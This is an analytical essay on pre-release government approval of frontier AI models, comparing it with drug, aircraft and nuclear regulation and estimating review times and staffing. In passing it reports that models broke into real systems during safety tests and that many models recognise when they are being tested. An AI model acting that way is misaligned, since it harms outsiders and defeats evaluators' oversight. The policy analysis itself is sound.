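Thalidomide is the best evidence that requiring approval before sale prevented harm, since nearly all its victims were born in countries that had allowed its sale, and the United States had not. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison, because when a drug is never sold, no one can count the people it would have harmed.

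Approval also changes what companies do before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI* that a company has a reason to run more tests if it expects the regulator to demand more evidence than it would want for itself. A company whose profits depend on its next product also has a reason to behave well, because the same regulator will judge that product. This incentive should be strong for AI developers, who release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

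The safety record of cars complicates the case for requiring government approval before sale. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1966, although no federal agency approves a car's crash safety in advance. Binding standards, recalls, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving all contributed. This suggests that a government can make a product much safer without approving it first, at least when each failure hurts only a few people and a recall can fix the units that haven't failed.

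Stein and colleagues scored nine industries on how uncertain and severe their risks are, how costly it is to check a company's claims, how sensitive the information is and how few companies dominate the market. They used rough proxies for most of these, such as measuring uncertainty by the length of technical standards. They then compared the scores with how much of the auditing public bodies do. The study wasn't designed to determine which arrangement works best.

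Public bodies did more where risks were high and a few companies dominated, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Stein and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the audits were effective. They assume that an arrangement works when it suits its industry, so their results describe what governments have chosen. Those choices may reflect experience of what works, or just as easily politics or habit.

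The older industries' failures give some support to the second step, because approval failed where one of the features was missing. The laboratory test did not predict Volkswagen's emissions on the road, FAA engineers did not see the change to MCAS, and no rule required officials to act on Bernice Eddy's warning about Cutter's vaccine.

Law also partly created these features. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug statutes and regulations helped define what counts as a new drug, and that doctors, pharmacists and insurers make an unapproved medicine hard to sell. The lack of such arrangements for AI today is therefore an objection to regulation only if something about the technology prevents governments from building them.

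### Defining an AI model

A drug regulator judges a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval, but an AI model is easier to alter. Carpenter and Ezell list further training and added software tools among the changes that can make a model more dangerous. The company that makes such a change may not have built the model, and may know too little about the original to test the altered version properly.

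The 2026 proposals use different criteria to decide what the rules cover. Anthropic would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Hassabis would use scores on a regularly updated set of tests. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given hacking ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would fall below Anthropic's threshold in just over two years. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense. Models would then need an initial test to determine whether the rules require further testing, which is tolerable if the initial test is cheap.

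Regulators could partly address the problem of changes to AI models by following the FAA, which reviews an altered aircraft mainly for what is new. Anthropic would similarly require its public reports when a model is materially more capable in one of the dangerous areas or has materially weaker safeguards. MCAS shows the weakness of letting the manufacturer judge whether a change is significant. A regulator could instead run a short set of tests on every new version and order a full review if the results changed by more than a fixed amount.

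Ball would rather regulate the developer than the model. He expects future models to change weekly or even hourly, perhaps differently for each user, and he worries about what companies do with models they never release. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly objects that a one-time certification fails if the system changes before the next test. This is a strong argument against relying on a single approval but a weaker one against testing models at all, because an auditor who examines only the company's procedures could miss a dangerous model that careful people had built by mistake. The FAA checks the factory as well as the design, and an AI regulator could likewise check the developer's procedures as well as its models.

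### Harms that nobody has measured

FDA reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and roughly how much it harms a patient. Catastrophic AI risks lack such well-established measures, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval. Experts can describe some dangers without being able to give them a probability, and they may fail to imagine others. Banks and regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but they did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

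The proposals reduce this problem by naming the dangers. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network is much easier than testing whether the model is safe. Hacking is now the best understood of the four dangers, partly because models have broken into real systems. Loss of control is much harder to test, especially since many models now recognise when someone is testing them. A regulator could therefore set firm limits for hacking sooner than for loss of control. It should not present a pass on the named dangers as proof that nothing else can go wrong.

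Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases. A test of 3,000 AI runs would be just as likely to miss a failure of the same frequency. After approval, doctors prescribe a new drug gradually and can report the first injuries, but a popular model might receive a million relevant requests in the first days after release and fail 1,000 times.

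Harms from AI may also spread, as Carpenter and Ezell warn. A bad drug usually injures only the people who take it, but a biological weapon made with a model's help could infect people who had never used the model, in countries whose governments had never approved it. Vaccines such as Cutter's are the closest precedent. However, specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs to look for in a vaccine, and Cutter could withdraw its product within weeks. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft may stop being apt, and writes that governments may need more aggressive measures if models come to resemble material for nuclear weapons.

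Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They note that American drug law took most of a century to develop, and that reviewers, statisticians and doctors improved the tests over that time. The FDA now approves many drugs on substitute measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because measuring survival would take too long. A model's score on a hacking exercise is a similar substitute for harm in the real world. But the FDA can later check whether shrinking tumours meant longer lives, while checking a biological-weapons test in the same way would mean waiting for an attack. Governments can learn from experience about frequent, limited harms, but they would have to set limits for the worst ones in advance.

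Staged release is another adaptation, and it resembles a clinical trial more closely than a single review does. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. OpenAI followed the same order with its limited launch of GPT-5.6, though at the government's request. A launch to selected partners can reveal accidents and faulty safeguards, but it will reveal much less about deliberate misuse because developers choose partners they trust.

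### Seeing and stopping a developer

Governments can find the main developers of frontier models fairly easily, because there are only a few and training a large model requires data centres whose owners could report unusually heavy use. Carpenter and Ezell think approval is easier to enforce in an industry with few companies. Frontier AI is still such an industry, but that could change if efficient training methods let many smaller groups build dangerous models.

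Inspecting what developers do internally is harder. A drug on a laboratory shelf does little harm, but a model can harm outsiders before its release, as the break-ins during safety tests showed. A thief could also copy it. Rules that apply only at release also don't cover a developer that uses a powerful model for its own research. The nuclear precedent fits better here than the FDA's, because the NRC requires permission to build and operate a reactor, whether or not the owner sells anything.

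Compulsory tests also need enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up trials that companies had agreed to run on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 trials. The drugs were already on sale, so the companies had less to lose by delaying. An AI regulator that relied on tests after release would need penalties that do not depend on the next approval.

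The events of June show that the American government can quickly stop an American model that the developer runs on its own servers, but not an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Hassabis wants the same tests for open and foreign models in the American market, but a ban on deployment would not delete copies already on people's computers. He told Axios that dangerous abilities could appear in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. Kahn says that a body controlling access to the American market could not stop another country from building a model for its army.

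This weakens the case for approval but does not destroy it. Suppose open models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability nine months after the leading American developer. Holding back the American model could give software companies up to nine months to fix the flaws it had found, though it would not prevent the danger. An American rule would achieve more if other governments adopted similar ones, as they did with drugs.

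### A 30-day review and four models in seven weeks

Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, if each model were reviewed for 30 days, Google alone would have an average of about 2.5 models under review at any time (4 models × 30 days ÷ 49 days). Reviews as long as those in the older industries would leave far more models under review at once.

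| Review | Length | Google models under review at once |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI review | Up to 30 days | About 2.5 |
| FDA's target for a standard drug application | 10 months | About 25 |
| FAA approval of the 737 MAX | 57 months | About 140 |

The FDA's ten-month review comes after the trials. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole regulatory process. Aircraft and drug reviews are slow partly because engineers have to build things and patients take time to recover or fall ill. Evaluators can repeat many AI tests in hours, so an AI review can be faster. But a trial that follows untrained people through weeks of laboratory work won't fit into 30 days unless it starts on an earlier version of the model.

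A 30-day review would not by itself make Google release fewer models. If the regulator has enough staff to review several at once, each model comes out a month later, but Google can release them at the same rate. The number of testers limits how many models the regulator can review at once. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing a model for a single threat could take up to 12 people. At that upper figure, testing for Amodei's four dangers would take 48 people per model, or nearly 120 to keep up with Google's releases. If six developers released models at Google's pace, the regulator would need about 700.

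That estimate is high, because not every release needs a full review and the same team can reuse its tools. If only one of Google's four models were new enough to need a full review, the total for six such developers would fall to about 180, which is still more than the number of technical staff at Britain's institute in 2025.

Stein and colleagues also estimate hundreds of staff, but by a different method. They scaled the number of people who audit each older industry to the American AI industry's revenue, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This gives 100 to 200 people if AI resembles medical devices, 600 to 900 if it resembles aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 if it resembles nuclear cybersecurity. The nuclear figure starts from only 40 people, so a small error in that number would change the estimate a lot. They acknowledge that revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits, because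 a company can earn ten times as much from the same model. Their figures and the calculation from Google's releases are both rough, but they suggest that an American regulator would need hundreds of testers rather than dozens or many thousands.

A delay takes up a larger share of a product's life for an AI developer than for a drug company. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the 90 days in the draft order as longer than a product cycle. Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months and rivals face no delay, a 30-day review takes away a quarter of it. If every rival waits the same 30 days, the period starts later but is hardly any shorter. A uniform rule therefore does less commercial damage than one that officials apply to only some companies.

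### The dispute over licensing

Sceptics of licensing object that regulators know too little. Amodei acknowledges that officials often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he thought these were good reasons to require only transparency, but he argues that the risks have since become clear enough for binding tests. His argument is convincing for hacking, but less so for dangers that evaluators still can't measure well.

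Ball adds that people learn to make a technology safe partly by using it. If the government restricts each new model to a hundred companies, developers will discover fewer faults in their safeguards, and groups that are already powerful will gain more power. Advocates of approval can reply that developers still learn something from a short, limited launch, but they have no good answer if officials keep the limits indefinitely.

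The worry that strict rules would protect incumbents is also reasonable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing them to protect its own position. Under Anthropic's thresholds, the cost of the tests is unlikely to protect incumbents. One of those thresholds is $1 billion in research spending, and a fee the size of the FDA's would be less than half a percent of that. A secret or changeable standard would protect incumbents more, because large companies can afford to keep people in Washington who know what officials want.

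Advocates of binding rules reply that a voluntary system is weakest when a company has most to lose by cooperating. Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory. The Center for American Progress argues that the government has already shown it will block models, so Congress should decide how. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that under unpublished rules a president could favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. It wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

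Ball shares much of this concern. He wants private auditors, while the Center wants stronger limits on the executive branch, but both prefer a statute to private negotiations with the White House. Sceptics and advocates still disagree about how many mistakes, and which kinds, to accept.

Suppose two in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. It will fail about 12 models, about ten of them safe. Sceptics can object that most of the blocked models should have gone on sale, though advocates can reply that the test blocked nearly all the dangerous ones. If each false alarm costs $500 million, the test is worth having when a dangerous release would do more than about $2.7 billion of harm. A quick second test of the models that failed would lower that figure, so both sides have reason to want one.
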